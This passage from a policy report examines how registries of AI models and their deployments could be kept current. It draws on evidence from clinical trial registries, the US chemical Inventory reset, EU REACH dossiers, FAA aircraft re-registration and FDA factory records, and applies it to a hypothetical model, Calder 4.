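Banks have kept inventories of mathematical models for much longer, because a faulty credit or trading model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance asking each bank to keep an inventory of the models it was using, developing or had recently retired. The agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, and told banks' internal auditors to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's supervisory arm has set similar expectations for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

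This arrangement deals with several of the failures above. The definition doesn't depend on whether software counts as AI, the bank's auditors check the list, and an examiner can ask for the records behind any entry. Outsiders can't tell how well it works, though, because examiners' findings on individual banks are confidential and neither country's supervisors publish an error rate for the inventories.

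Purchased models are hard to track even in finance. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of reported AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because someone else had built it. A bank can list every supplier's product and still not know that a supplier has moved from Calder 4.1 to 4.2.

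## Keeping entries up to date: the record of clinical trial registries

Anyone can download the records on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical trials, and see when each entry last changed, whereas outsiders can't check a bank's model inventory. Researchers have used the registry for more than a decade to measure what happens to entries after filing.

### What filers must report, and when

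The National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, but each trial has one "responsible party", usually the sponsor or an investigator, who must keep its entry current. Library staff check submissions for apparent errors and inconsistencies, and can send comments that the responsible party must answer. They review only what is on the form, so an entry can pass even if it lists a finished trial as still recruiting.

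The current federal rule in the eCFR sets these deadlines for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017:

| Event | Deadline for the update |
|---|---|
| The trial, or one of its sites, starts or stops recruiting | 30 days |
| The first participant joins | 30 days |
| The trial reaches its actual completion date | 30 days |
| The responsible party or its contact details change | 30 days |
| A device under test gains or loses FDA approval | 15 days |
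| The filer notices an error, or staff point one out | 15 days |
| Most other details change | Once every 12 months |
| Nothing changes | Confirm the entry every 12 months |

For older trials, the 30-day deadline applies only to a change in recruitment status and the end of data collection for the trial's main question. CU Anschutz's *ClinicalTrials.gov Tip of the Week*, advice to researchers at a University of Colorado medical campus, explains that the filing system marks overdue entries with a "Not Recently Updated" error. Filers can generally stop updating an entry once they have submitted all the results the law requires. Every earlier version of an entry stays public, so an official can look up a trial's status on a past date. The official in the Calder case needed that kind of history for LetterBrief.

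The site changes an open trial's status to "unknown" once its completion date has passed and nobody has confirmed the status for two years. The label warns readers without deleting anything, and the registry doesn't have to investigate. The rule used to be stricter. Under the site's 2013 *Glossary Definition*, two years without confirmation were enough, whatever the completion date. Now an abandoned trial with a distant completion date can show "recruiting" until that date, which the filer chooses.

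### How late updates arrive

In *Discrepancies between ClinicalTrials.gov recruitment status and actual trial status* (2017), Jones, Safferman and colleagues drew a random sample of 405 trials registered between 2010 and 2012. The registry listed 313 of them as finished or stopped, and for these the researchers compared the date the trial ended with the date the filer updated its status. The median delay was 141 days, and 29 per cent of the updates came more than a year late. Three-quarters took at least 48 days, although the legal deadline for trials that the law covers is 30 days.

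The registry showed the other 92 trials as ongoing or "unknown". Jones and colleagues searched the medical literature for each and found published results for 34, or 37 per cent. Including the 91 trials updated over a year late, 125 trials, or 31 per cent of the sample, had a status that was wrong or long overdue.

The 31 per cent overstates how many entries were out of date at the time of the study, because filers had already corrected the 91 late ones. Only the other 34, or 8 per cent of the sample, were demonstrably wrong at that point. The true figure must be higher, since a literature search can't find a trial that ended without publishing anything. An official looking for trials that are still running would care more about the 37 per cent, because she would be working from the entries that don't show an end.

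Another way to find stale entries is to compare two registries. In *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, Fleminger and Goldacre (2018) matched entries in ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU Clinical Trials Register by cross-referenced identification numbers or identical titles, and found 10,492 trials with a comparable status in both. For 16.2 per cent of these, one registry showed the trial as ongoing and the other as completed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the EU entry was the one still marked "ongoing". Of the 4,530 trials that the EU register showed as ongoing, 33.9 per cent had ended according to ClinicalTrials.gov. Of those that ClinicalTrials.gov showed as ongoing, 5.1 per cent had ended according to the EU register.

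The 5.1 per cent figure probably makes ClinicalTrials.gov look more up to date than it was. Comparing the registries reveals an outdated entry only if the other registry has the right status, and sponsors seldom updated the EU register first. If a sponsor updated neither, the entries agreed and the trial counted as consistent.

The EU register's structure also made it harder to tell whether a trial had finished. The register holds a separate entry for each country in which a trial runs, and Fleminger and Goldacre counted a trial as ongoing if any of those entries was still open, so one forgotten entry could make a finished trial look active. Sponsors are not always to blame for outdated records. EU filings pass through national regulators, and *Trends and variation in data* (DeVito et al., 2022) describes how administrative problems at the UK regulator in 2019 kept some registrations from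 reaching the public site. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) mentions reports that the 2025 US government shutdown delayed the posting of entries on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Adami and Ries (2023), in *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, collected the first COVID-19 trials that registries worldwide had listed by 1 April 2020 and checked their entries again on 11 August 2022. They examined 490 trials of treatments and other interventions, excluding 103 that filers had marked as discontinued. By their count, filers had not properly updated 327 of the 490 entries (66.7 per cent). Of these, 177 still showed "recruiting" after the trial's completion date, and 150 showed "not recruiting" although the start date had passed. For 24.3 per cent of the trials, the entry had not changed since registration.

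The two-thirds figure is somewhat too high. Adami and Ries's "not recruiting" group included trials marked as active but closed to new patients, which is the correct status for a trial still following its existing patients. Counting only trials that had passed their completion date without being marked as completed gives 310, or 63 per cent. If the 103 discontinued trials are added back to the total as correct entries, since their filers had reported the change, the share falls to 52 per cent.

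On Adami and Ries's measure, 95 per cent of the trials on the Chinese registry were out of date, compared with 48 per cent on ClinicalTrials.gov and 3 per cent on the Iranian registry. The Iranian result is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the registry's 36 completed entries had never changed. Researchers had apparently registered those trials after they were over. Such entries can't go out of date, but they were missing while the trials were running. On ClinicalTrials.gov, every entry had been updated at least once, but nearly half still counted as out of date.

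### Large sponsors and small ones

DeVito and Goldacre (2021), in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, measured whether filers met their legal duties. They downloaded ClinicalTrials.gov on 18 January 2021, identified 27,645 trials that the law covered, and tested five duties. One was the duty to report results within a year, which sponsors met for only 39.5 per cent of trials. The other four were:

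| Duty | Trials it applied to | Share that met it | Median delay when late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of the first participant | 27,645 | 88.4% | 111 days |
| Confirm the entry within the past year | 16,709 | 75.6% | 275 days |
| Apply in time to postpone results | 1,354 | 66.0% | 72 days |
| Supply the trial's protocol and analysis plan with its results | 5,449 | 99.1% | Not given |

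Confirmations are due yearly, so an entry whose confirmation is 275 days late was last confirmed about 21 months ago. The figure for documents is nearly perfect because it covers only trials whose results had already passed the library's checks, which gave staff a chance to notice a missing document before they published anything. But the yearly confirmation depends on someone at the sponsor remembering a date.

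How well sponsors remembered depended heavily on how many trials they had registered.

| Trials registered by the sponsor | Registered on time | Confirmed within the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 86.1% | 61.6% |
| 12 to 220 | 85.8% | 67.1% |
| 221 to 987 | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 988 to 3,341 | 93.1% | 91.7% |

Small sponsors registered new trials almost as punctually as large ones, but they were much worse at returning to the entries afterwards. The difference probably comes from staff and routine, since a sponsor with a thousand trials can employ people solely to maintain entries. Companies had confirmed 75.7 per cent of their entries and other sponsors 75.5 per cent, although companies did somewhat better once DeVito and Goldacre adjusted for the number of trials and other differences. Their measure counts an entry as confirmed even if the filer entered the date without checking anything.

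In 2026 papers on particular diseases and treatments, the share of studies labelled "unknown" varied widely. *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies* covers machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs. On 13 September 2026 the label applied to 114 of its 493 studies, or 23.1 per cent, and companies led fewer than 5 per cent of them. *Application of PI3K inhibitors in breast cancer treatment*, a survey of trials of one class of cancer drugs, reports the label on 5 of 87 trials, or 5.7 per cent. These samples are too small to separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the age of the trials.

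Few sponsors update a trial's registry entry once its status is listed as unknown. *Use and reporting of patient-reported outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of lymphoma trials, found 62 of 453 registered trials with unknown status. Over the next two years, sponsors confirmed the status of only five of the 62.

### Trials past their own end date

The most recent measurement of the whole registry comes from Data Lookout, a company that sells alerts about changes to trial entries. For *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026), it downloaded the entry for every trial of a treatment or other intervention listed as recruiting on 16 August 2026. Of these 47,419 trials, 13,517 (28.5 per cent) had passed the date on which the sponsor expected to finish collecting data for the main question.

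In 728 of these cases the filer had marked the date as "actual", which can be correct. For example, a Janssen trial in a muscle disease has posted its results and is still recruiting, and its sponsor edited the entry in July 2026. The other 12,789 entries had an estimated date that had already passed, so at least one field in each must be out of date, because either the trial has stopped recruiting or the estimate needs to move. These entries make up 27 per cent of all trials listed as recruiting, and the stale share is at least that high, since an entry can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Nobody had edited 97 per cent of these entries since the date passed. One breast cancer trial from Rocky Mountain Cancer Centers was last edited in June 2014 and is still listed as "recruiting".

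Data Lookout points out that leaving an estimated completion date in place after it has passed breaks no rule, because a sponsor has to correct the date within 30 days only once the trial is actually complete. For trials the law covers, that defence lasts a year at most, because the filer must then confirm the whole entry. Filers had not edited 30.4 per cent of the entries listed as recruiting for more than a year, though some of those trials fall outside the law.

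That 30.4 per cent includes about 3,400 entries, or 7.1 per cent of all recruiting trials, that nobody had edited for more than two years. Under the 2013 definition, all of these would have been marked "unknown". The current rule applies that label only after the completion date has passed, and sponsors tend to postpone that date. Of the 6,444 changes to completion dates that Data Lookout recorded between March and August 2026, 74 per cent moved the date later, typically by five months.

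Going by these figures, little seems to have improved. Pfiffner, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source*, found that between 14 and 46 per cent of trials listed as open had completion dates that had already passed, depending on the disease or drug. They used each trial's final completion date, which often falls later than the date Data Lookout used, so the two studies can't show whether the problem has grown. The deadlines that took effect in 2017 have evidently not solved the problem.

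### What obsolete drug listings cost Medicare

An outdated entry can cost a great deal when another agency relies on it. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, covers prescription drugs through private insurers but does not cover drugs people can buy without a prescription. In August 2026, the health department's inspectors (HHS OIG) reported in *CMS Oversight Did Not Prevent Medicare Part D Sponsors From Making...* (2026) that insurers had made $587.7 million in ineligible payments for five such drugs between 2021 and 2023, on 16.8 million prescriptions.

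Nearly all the money, $562.1 million, went on generic versions of Voltaren, an arthritis pain treatment applied to the skin. The brand-name product moved from prescription to over-the-counter sale in February 2020. Makers of generic versions then had to relabel them or stop selling them, but eight generics were still on sale as prescription drugs in 2023. The FDA's National Drug Code Directory, which the same inspectors' office tested in 2005, relies on details from manufacturers, so it still listed these products as prescription-only. Medicare officials used the Directory to update their own file of drugs that insurers may cover.

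The payments had two causes, outdated FDA data and a gap in Medicare's own rules, and the inspectors did not estimate how much of the sum was due to each. Medicare let insurers keep paying for existing stock with the old label and never set an end date. The inspectors allowed a year for old stock before counting any payment as ineligible. Their only recommendation was to set a cut-off date, which could have prevented many of the payments even if the Directory had stayed as it was. They did not try to recover the money, because the insurers had followed Medicare's file and guidance. The sum is also larger than Medicare's net loss, since some patients would presumably have received another covered drug instead.

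The Directory was out of date even though its entries matched the packets in the pharmacy, because the packets themselves had the wrong label. Manufacturers must certify their listings every year, but a firm could truthfully certify that it still sold its product with a prescription label. The FDA published a correct list of the brand-name drugs that had switched, but it had set no deadline for the generics to follow and relied on complaints from rival manufacturers to find those that hadn't. In December 2025 it introduced a six-month deadline.

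An AI registry could fail in the same way if a change to one entry affects others. Suppose Calder decides that version 4.2 is unsuitable for medical use and updates its own entry the same day. LetterBrief's entry would still list 4.2 and a medical purpose, and its maker could confirm both in good faith. The regulator would have to find every entry that names 4.2 and give each filer a deadline to respond.

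### What to expect from AI providers and deployers

The finding about large sponsors should also apply to entries for models. A few companies develop most of the leading models (Segreto's count of flagship releases covered seven companies), and each has many versions to register and can afford staff to do it. A much wider range of organisations would register deployments, and most would have only one or two entries to maintain.

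If Calder 4's 700 deployments had the confirmation rate of the smallest trial sponsors, 431 would have been confirmed in the past year. Having the 20 software firms each file for their 30 clients would add only about 33 confirmed entries among those 600, because trial sponsors of that size confirmed 67.1 per cent. If Calder filed all 700, the rate for sponsors of its size would give 587, but Calder doesn't know what the software firms' clients use the model for. These estimates are rough because they use the number of trials as a proxy for staff and routine. A software firm that automates its filings could do much better than a university with 30 trials.

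The trial studies are much less reassuring about speed. DeVito and Goldacre showed that large sponsors keep up with a yearly duty, but not that they report a change within days. Jones and colleagues found a median delay of 141 days. By the formula for reporting delays in the earlier section, that delay would leave an entry that changes once every two years stale only about 18 per cent of the time. For a deployment that follows a product line and changes four times a year, the entry would be stale 79 per cent of the time. Even a 48-day delay, which only the quickest quarter of trial sponsors matched or beat, would leave it stale 41 per cent of the time.

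AI providers could keep registry entries current more easily than trial sponsors can. A new version goes live at an exact moment, through software the provider controls, and that software could also send the registry an update. Providers also have a commercial reason to announce retirements, because their customers' products stop working when an old version disappears, whereas trial sponsors gain little by marking a trial as finished.

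Deployers are closer to trial sponsors in this respect. Trial filers failed to report the end of a trial more often than any other change, and a hospital that stops using LetterBrief has no more reason to tell a registry than a research team that has treated its last patient. The COVID-19 trials may be the best guide to how deployers' entries would go out of date, because a new legal deadline would also bring a rush of first-time filers, many of whom would never return to their entries.

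## Marking and removing dead entries: the record of chemical inventories

Filers often fail to report that something has ended, so a regulator needs a rule for entries that nobody has updated in years. The regulator can leave them alone, label them or delete them. Without a rule, the list keeps growing, because filers benefit from adding entries but not from removing them.

The US list of industrial chemicals is an extreme case. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep an Inventory of all chemicals in commerce. Companies may not make or import a chemical that isn't on it unless an exemption applies. A company that stops making a solvent saves nothing by having the entry removed, and would have to go through EPA's approval process for new chemicals if it later wanted to start again.

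### Four decades of additions

The first TSCA Inventory listed about 62,000 chemicals that were on the market in the late 1970s, according to *EPA Releases Updated TSCA Inventory* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Companies later added about 24,000 new ones. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, complains in *EPA successfully completes the Inventory reset* that no chemicals were removed and that EPA had no way to note which were still in use. EPA considered a clean-up under George W. Bush, and Congress debated one for years before ordering a "reset" in 2016.

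### How the reset worked

Congress set a ten-year look-back period ending on 21 June 2016, and EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Requirements* (2017) set out the procedure. A chemical counted as active if any company had made, imported or processed it for a non-exempt commercial purpose during those ten years.

EPA started with the records it already had. Companies that make large amounts of a chemical report to the agency every four years, and EPA marked every chemical in the 2012 or 2016 reports as active without requiring a further notice. It did the same for chemicals added to the Inventory since June 2006.

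For the rest, manufacturers and importers had 180 days from 11 August 2017 to send a notice. One notice per chemical was enough, so a company with a receipt for a competitor's notice didn't have to file its own. EPA had planned to ask when each company had made the chemical, but dropped the question after companies objected to the work. As a result, the Inventory doesn't show whether an active chemical is in daily production or was last made in 2007.

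EPA then published a draft list. Processors, which buy chemicals and use them to make other products, had until 5 October 2018 to report any that were missing. EPA kept the entry for any chemical that nobody had reported, but labelled it "inactive". The label took legal effect on 5 August 2019, 90 days after a formal memorandum, which gave companies time to correct mistakes. *The Updated TSCA Inventory* (2019), by the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that errors were most likely for chemicals that companies had first made or used after the look-back period ended in June 2016.

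Since August 2019, companies have had to notify EPA before making or processing a chemical labeled inactive. They can file up to 90 days before they start, and EPA changes the label to "active" when it receives the notice. The label does not indicate whether the chemical is safe.

EPA expected manufacturers to spend about 38,600 hours on the reset. It expected some 284,000 processors to spend 3.3 hours each reading the rule, or about 937,000 hours in all, even though it expected only 100 of them to file. An AI rule that required every deployer to work out whether it had to register could waste time in the same way.

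### What the 47 per cent measures

Companies sent more than 90,000 responses. EPA (2019) announced that 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals on the Inventory, or 47 per cent, were active. The other 53 per cent were dead entries, nearly twice the share in the Drug Code Directory in 2005.

The result depends heavily on the definition of "active". The American Chemistry Council argued that a better guide was the 8,707 chemicals on the public list that companies had reported in 2016, when the threshold for most was 25,000 pounds a year. That is about 10 per cent of the Inventory. The industry may prefer a shorter list because EPA uses the active label when it decides which chemicals to assess first. But a shorter list could leave out chemicals that do harm even in small volumes.

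Age was a poor sign that an entry was dead. Bergeson & Campbell suggested that perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 of the active chemicals had been added after the first Inventory. If so, about half of the original chemicals were still active, compared with only a third to two-fifths of the newer ones. The estimate is indirect because it relies on the number of active chemicals with confidential names, and companies may have given up some confidentiality claims. Even so, deleting the oldest entries would probably have removed many active chemicals and kept many inactive ones.

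### Why the active count has risen

Later totals appear in EPA's *Now Available* (2020) and in further notices with the same title.

| Notice | Chemicals listed | Active |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, February 2019 | 86,228 | 40,655 |
| EPA, March 2020 | 86,405 | 41,484 |
| EPA, June 2020 | 86,405 | 41,587 |
| EPA, early 2024 | 86,741 | 42,293 |
| EPA, August 2025 | 86,862 | 42,578 |

The Inventory grew by only 634 chemicals while its active list grew by 1,923. New chemicals go straight onto the active list, so unless EPA also deleted many entries, nearly 1,300 chemicals must have moved from inactive to active. About half had moved by March 2020, which suggests that many of the early moves were corrections by companies that had missed the reset.

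No routine procedure moves a chemical from active back to inactive. A notice remains valid even if the company that filed it never starts production, and EPA won't reverse the label on request because a competitor may have started production relying on it. The agency left open the possibility of a later rule for such cases. In January 2021 it announced that it would reopen reporting for the same ten years, but it later decided not to, according to EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule*.

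Dead entries are therefore building up again. If about half of the original chemicals fell out of use in nearly 40 years, the yearly loss was a little under 2 per cent. At that rate, 700 or 800 chemicals fall out of use each year but are still labelled active.

### European dossiers that nobody reopened

The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to update their safety dossiers "without undue delay" when the facts change. Cornu (2019), an official at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), reported in *Registration-dossiers* that companies had never updated 67 per cent of the more than 90,000 dossiers. Many of those were recent, because the last big registration deadline fell in 2018, but the share was still 45 per cent among dossiers more than four years old. An untouched dossier may still be correct. However, most updates followed a request or a letter from ECHA, so companies were evidently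 not watching for changes themselves.

Cornu also reported that ECHA had checked 1,780 dossiers by 2017 and found more than two-thirds of them non-compliant in at least one respect. Nearly two-thirds of ECHA's requests for more information concerned health and environmental hazards, often because a company had skipped a test without a proper justification. The non-compliance rate therefore reflects dossiers that were inadequate from the start more than stale ones. ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23 per cent of the total, by the end of 2024, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025).

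For ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), consultants asked companies why they didn't update their registrations. Many regarded registration as the end of the process, and 68 per cent of respondents had no system for noticing new data. Companies that make the same substance file jointly, and most had paid a single fee to use the shared dossier. Some groups broke up once they had their registration numbers, leaving it unclear who should update the dossier or pay for it.

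The checks also discouraged updates. ECHA tests every part of a resubmitted dossier for completeness, even the unchanged parts, and its staff stopped about 21 per cent of submissions for a manual check. A company that wanted to correct one line risked having to fix the whole file. An AI registry can avoid this by letting a hospital change a phone number without rechecking the rest of its entry.

The consultants recommended an update about every three years, with a way for companies to declare that nothing had changed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) instead set deadlines tied to particular events. Companies have three months to report a new composition or a change of identity, six months for new knowledge of a risk, and twelve for a revised safety report. Companies that stop making or importing a substance must report this within three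 months, and must update the dossier before they restart.

These deadlines apply only once a company has something to report, so when ECHA hears nothing, it still can't tell whether the company has no changes or has forgotten to report them. APA Engineering, a compliance software vendor, says ECHA and national authorities are now looking for missed updates, starting with hazardous substances that companies may use only with special authorisation.

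### Aircraft registrations that expire

The US aircraft registry had the same problem until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made registrations expire. Owners had to report a sale, a scrapped aircraft or a new address, and many didn't. From 1980 the FAA sent a report form to owners whose entries had been inactive for three years, but it eventually told them they didn't need to return it if nothing had changed. A missing reply could then mean either that the entry was right or that the owner had died.

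FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) estimated that about a third of its 357,000 records were wrong. From October 2010 it cancelled the indefinite registrations in stages over three years, and owners who wanted to keep flying had to register again and then renew every three years. The agency had compared several renewal periods:

| Option | Projected share of wrong records | Cost over 20 years |
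|---|---|---|
| Old system | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every 7 years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every 5 years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every 3 years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

Even the seven-year option would have cost less than the old system and cut the error rate by two-fifths. Moving from five years to three would keep about 18,800 more records correct for an extra $16 million, or roughly $43 per record per year. All these error rates are projections that the FAA had not tested.

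The registry shrank from 359,942 aircraft the day before the programme began to 342,937 at the end of 2012, with another 36,803 expired records waiting for staff to cancel them, according to Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear*. On an aviation enthusiasts' forum, Wanttaja counted 72,888 cancellations in FAA files by mid-November 2013, though some of those aircraft would have left the registry anyway. The FAA had expected more, predicting on its web page for owners, *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration*, that at least 100,000 aircraft would not re-register.

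Expiry removed aircraft whose owners had disappeared, but it did little to improve the entries that remained. *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety* (2013), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA didn't compare renewals with the original records. In a random sample of 68 aircraft held in trust for foreign owners, 37 had incomplete records. Owners could renew online only if they reported no changes, and those with corrections had to use a paper form, so it was easier to renew without correcting errors.

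In 2018 Congress told the FAA to extend registration to seven years for non-commercial private aircraft. The agency had no list of these aircraft, and one aircraft can make a private flight and a commercial flight on the same day, so it extended the period for everyone (FAA, 2022). The change took effect on 23 January 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The FAA projected that seven-year renewal would leave almost four times as many wrong records as three-year renewal. Because the extension also covered existing certificates, none came up for renewal again until 2026. The FAA can demand a correction sooner, but only if it learns that an entry is wrong.

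### What "retired" can mean for an AI model

The TSCA Inventory needs only two labels because EPA asks only whether anybody has made a chemical. Providers of AI models use "retired" for several different situations. Calder might call version 4.1 retired when it stops accepting new customers for it, or when it shuts the version down on its own servers while a cloud company keeps running it, as Amazon did with Claude 3 Haiku. A hospital group might have a contract that keeps 4.1 running for two more years. If Calder had published the weights, "retired" would mean only that Calder no longer supported them.

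Each version's label should show separately whether anyone can still start using it and whether anyone still uses it. A buyer wants to know the first, an official running a recall wants to know the second, and one status field can't record both.

| Label for a version | Can new users start? | Is anyone still using it? | Who can report the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | Yes | Yes | Provider |
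| Closed to new users | No | Yes | Provider |
| Contract customers only | No | Named customers, until a stated date | Provider or cloud company |
| Shut down | No | No | Provider and every cloud company that ran it |
| Weights published, support ended | Yes, from any copy | Unknown | Provider, for the end of support only |

A registry can safely mark a model "shut down" only when its last host has stopped running it. EPA can't tell when the last maker of a chemical has stopped, because one company's notice makes the chemical active for everyone and the Inventory doesn't track each maker. An AI registry could list every company that hosts a model such as 4.1, each with its own end date. No such list is possible for a model with published weights, and its entry should stay open indefinitely so that an official who finds a flaw can at least issue a public warning.

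Deployments need simpler labels: in use, paused, or ended on a given date. They also need "unconfirmed", which the registry's software would apply when a deployer misses a confirmation, much as ClinicalTrials.gov applies "unknown". "Unconfirmed" would mean only that nobody has filed, not that the hospital has stopped using the model.

### When an entry expires and the model is still running

Suppose all 700 Calder 4 deployments are on the registry at the yearly deadline, but 100 of them have ended. If deployers confirm at the rate of the smallest trial sponsors, 61.6 per cent, they confirm about 370 of the 600 that are still running and none of the 100 that have ended. If the registry deletes the unconfirmed entries, it removes all 100 dead ones but also loses 230 running deployments, and its coverage falls to 62 per cent. If it labels them "unconfirmed" instead, the official has 330 such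 entries, 70 per cent of which are still running. In a recall, she makes 100 useless calls but reaches 230 deployers who would otherwise have heard nothing.

The FAA takes a similar precaution. After a registration lapses, it waits 30 days, writes to the owner if it has a good address, and allows 60 days for a reply before staff cancel the aircraft's number. It then keeps that number out of use for five years, because the aircraft may still be flying. For the same reason, an AI registry should never give an expired identifier to another model.

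Expiry is riskier if it also makes use of the product illegal. Airlines and lenders told the FAA that a missed form could ground an aircraft or void its insurance, and the agency responded by sending two reminders, the first 180 days before expiry. If a hospital's entry lapsed because a clerk had left, the result could be worse than a stale entry. The hospital might have to switch off LetterBrief in the middle of a working week, or it might keep using LetterBrief and say nothing, since a late filing would be an admission that it had broken the law.

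Reactivating an entry should therefore be quick. The obvious response to the decimal comma fault is to go back to version 4.1, which the registry may already list as shut down. If Calder needed permission to do that, hospitals would have to keep using the faulty version or go without the model while they waited. A notice like EPA's, which identifies the company and the chemical and takes effect on receipt, would let Calder switch back the same day and leave a record.

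A look-back period that suits chemicals is far too long for models. With a ten-year period, every commercial large language model ever sold would count as active. Hosted versions usually last 12 to 18 months, so an entry that nobody has confirmed for two years almost certainly names a version its provider has shut down. A hospital that used that version may still be summarising letters every day with its successor, so the registry should mark the version as out of date and leave the deployment open until someone confirms that it has ended.

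## Checking a registry against the world

An official needs a second list that the filers didn't write to find out whether a hospital with an "unconfirmed" entry still uses the model, or whether another clinic uses it and never registered. Reconciliation means matching the two lists, investigating the differences and correcting whichever list is wrong. The FDA tried for years to do this with foreign factories that make drugs and medical devices for the American market, and struggled most with the matching.

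### Two counts of the same factories

In the 2007 fiscal year, about 3,000 foreign drug factories had registered with the FDA. The agency's import database, which draws on customs records, showed that importers had offered drugs from 6,760 foreign factories for entry into the United States. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008) found errors in both sets of records.

Factories had to renew their registration every year, but the FDA didn't deactivate registrations that weren't renewed. Some registered factories had closed or stopped supplying the United States without telling the agency, and others had never supplied it. Registration was free, and some firms signed up because buyers in their own markets mistook it for FDA approval. The agency didn't routinely check whether a registered factory made anything for American patients.

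The errors in the import database came from customs brokers, who generated an identification number from each factory's name and address. These numbers were unreliable, so one factory could have several records. The FDA couldn't estimate how many duplicates there were, so it could learn almost nothing about coverage from the two totals. The lists would have agreed perfectly if each registered factory had 2.25 import records on average, but if there were no duplicates, at least 56 per cent of the factories in the import database were unregistered.

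The gap was wider for medical devices. According to Crosse's *Medical Devices* (2008), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, 4,983 foreign factories had registered as makers of medium- or high-risk devices by September 2007. The import database showed as many as 22,008 makers of medium-risk devices and 3,575 makers of high-risk ones, and some factories made both.

The two databases couldn't exchange data, so FDA staff compared them by hand. For drugs, they used the registration database and other records to list 3,249 factories to rank for inspection, then had to check the import database to see whether factories had shipped anything. The FDA could find no earlier inspection for 2,133 of them. Some of these were working factories that nobody had visited, and others had stopped exporting or never started, but the agency couldn't say how many there were of each. In early 2008 it traced a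 contaminated ingredient in the blood thinner heparin to a Chinese factory it had never inspected.

### What the FDA changed

GAO recommended that the FDA enforce the yearly renewal and verify what factories told it when they registered. The FDA had already begun to clean up its device registry. From October 2007, device makers had to register again online, and many had to pay a yearly fee of $1,706. About half of the previously registered factories had re-registered by April 2008. By early May, shortly before the FDA's deadline for the rest, the number of foreign factories listed for medium-risk and high-risk devices had fallen to 4,284. Crosse noted that some of those might still drop out.

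The FDA began to ask each drug factory for a D-U-N-S number, an identifier that Dun & Bradstreet assigns to businesses. An outside number helps because someone other than the filer maintains the record behind it. From autumn 2009 the FDA compared the country on each registration with the country in Dun & Bradstreet's file and sent back any registration that didn't match. It also hired contractors to visit drug factories. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2010) reports that by July 2010 they had visited 43, and seven didn't appear to exist at the registered address. The FDA chose factories that looked unusual, such as one whose imports included both pickles and a drug ingredient, so the share of such factories in the whole registry was probably lower than 16 per cent.

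The FDA carried out a larger clean-up in 2011. It wrote to foreign factories whose registrations had lapsed and, according to GAO, deactivated 1,623 that failed to register again or reply. It then sent warning letters to unregistered factories that were still making drugs, and told border staff that they could detain those factories' products. A July 2012 law required a unique identifier for registration, and the government chose the D-U-N-S number.

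| Foreign drug factories | 2007 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | About 3,000 | About 3,200 | Not given |
| In the import database | 6,760 | About 7,000 | Not given |
| On the FDA's list for planning inspections | 3,249 | 3,765 | About 3,000 |
| No earlier inspection on record | 66% | 64% | 33% |

By 2016 the FDA had a more accurate and complete list, as GAO acknowledged. The figure fell from 64 to 33 per cent both because the agency was removing dead entries and because it was inspecting many more factories, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

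A shared identifier links two lists only if both use it. In 2009, the customs service agreed to the FDA's request to put D-U-N-S numbers on import records, but by March 2010 it hadn't changed its system or set a date for doing so. An AI regulator that depends on another agency's records should expect similar delays.

### The same exercise for Calder 4

Suppose the official obtains the customer bills of Calder and the 20 software firms, and together the bills show all 700 deployments. If the official matched them perfectly against the registry's 840 entries, 630 entries would pair with a bill. The match would also reveal the 70 missing deployments and 210 dead entries from the earlier example.

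Now suppose a tenth of the 630 genuine matches fail because the hospital's name differs between the bill and the registry. She now sees 133 apparently missing deployments and 273 apparently dead entries, and 63 in each group are false. If she deleted every entry without a bill, she would remove 63 deployments that are still running. A company registration number on both lists would prevent most of these errors and take much less work than checking 406 mismatches by phone.

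### Where an AI regulator could find a second list

No single source covers every deployment, but each of the seven below would reveal some that a filer had left out.

| Source | What it could reveal | Blind spot | Legal access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting records | Which customers call or run which version, and when | Models on an organisation's own computers; resellers' customers; purpose | Power to demand customer records, with a duty to keep them confidential |
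| Model-sharing sites | Which open-weight models exist and which models they derive from | Who runs a model after downloading it | None for public pages; an order for download logs |
| App stores | Consumer products, their makers and release dates | Browser-based products and business software; often the model inside | None for current listings; a formal request for removed apps and user numbers |
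| Procurement records | What public bodies buy, from whom and for what | Private buyers; free trials; AI features added to software already bought | None for published notices; audit powers or information requests for contracts |
| Incident reports | Products in use where something went wrong | Places where nothing failed or nobody noticed | Agreement with the agency that holds the reports; protection of patients' details |
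| Payment records | Customers who pay a provider but never registered | Free models; AI bundled into a larger bill; purpose | Statutory power or court order |
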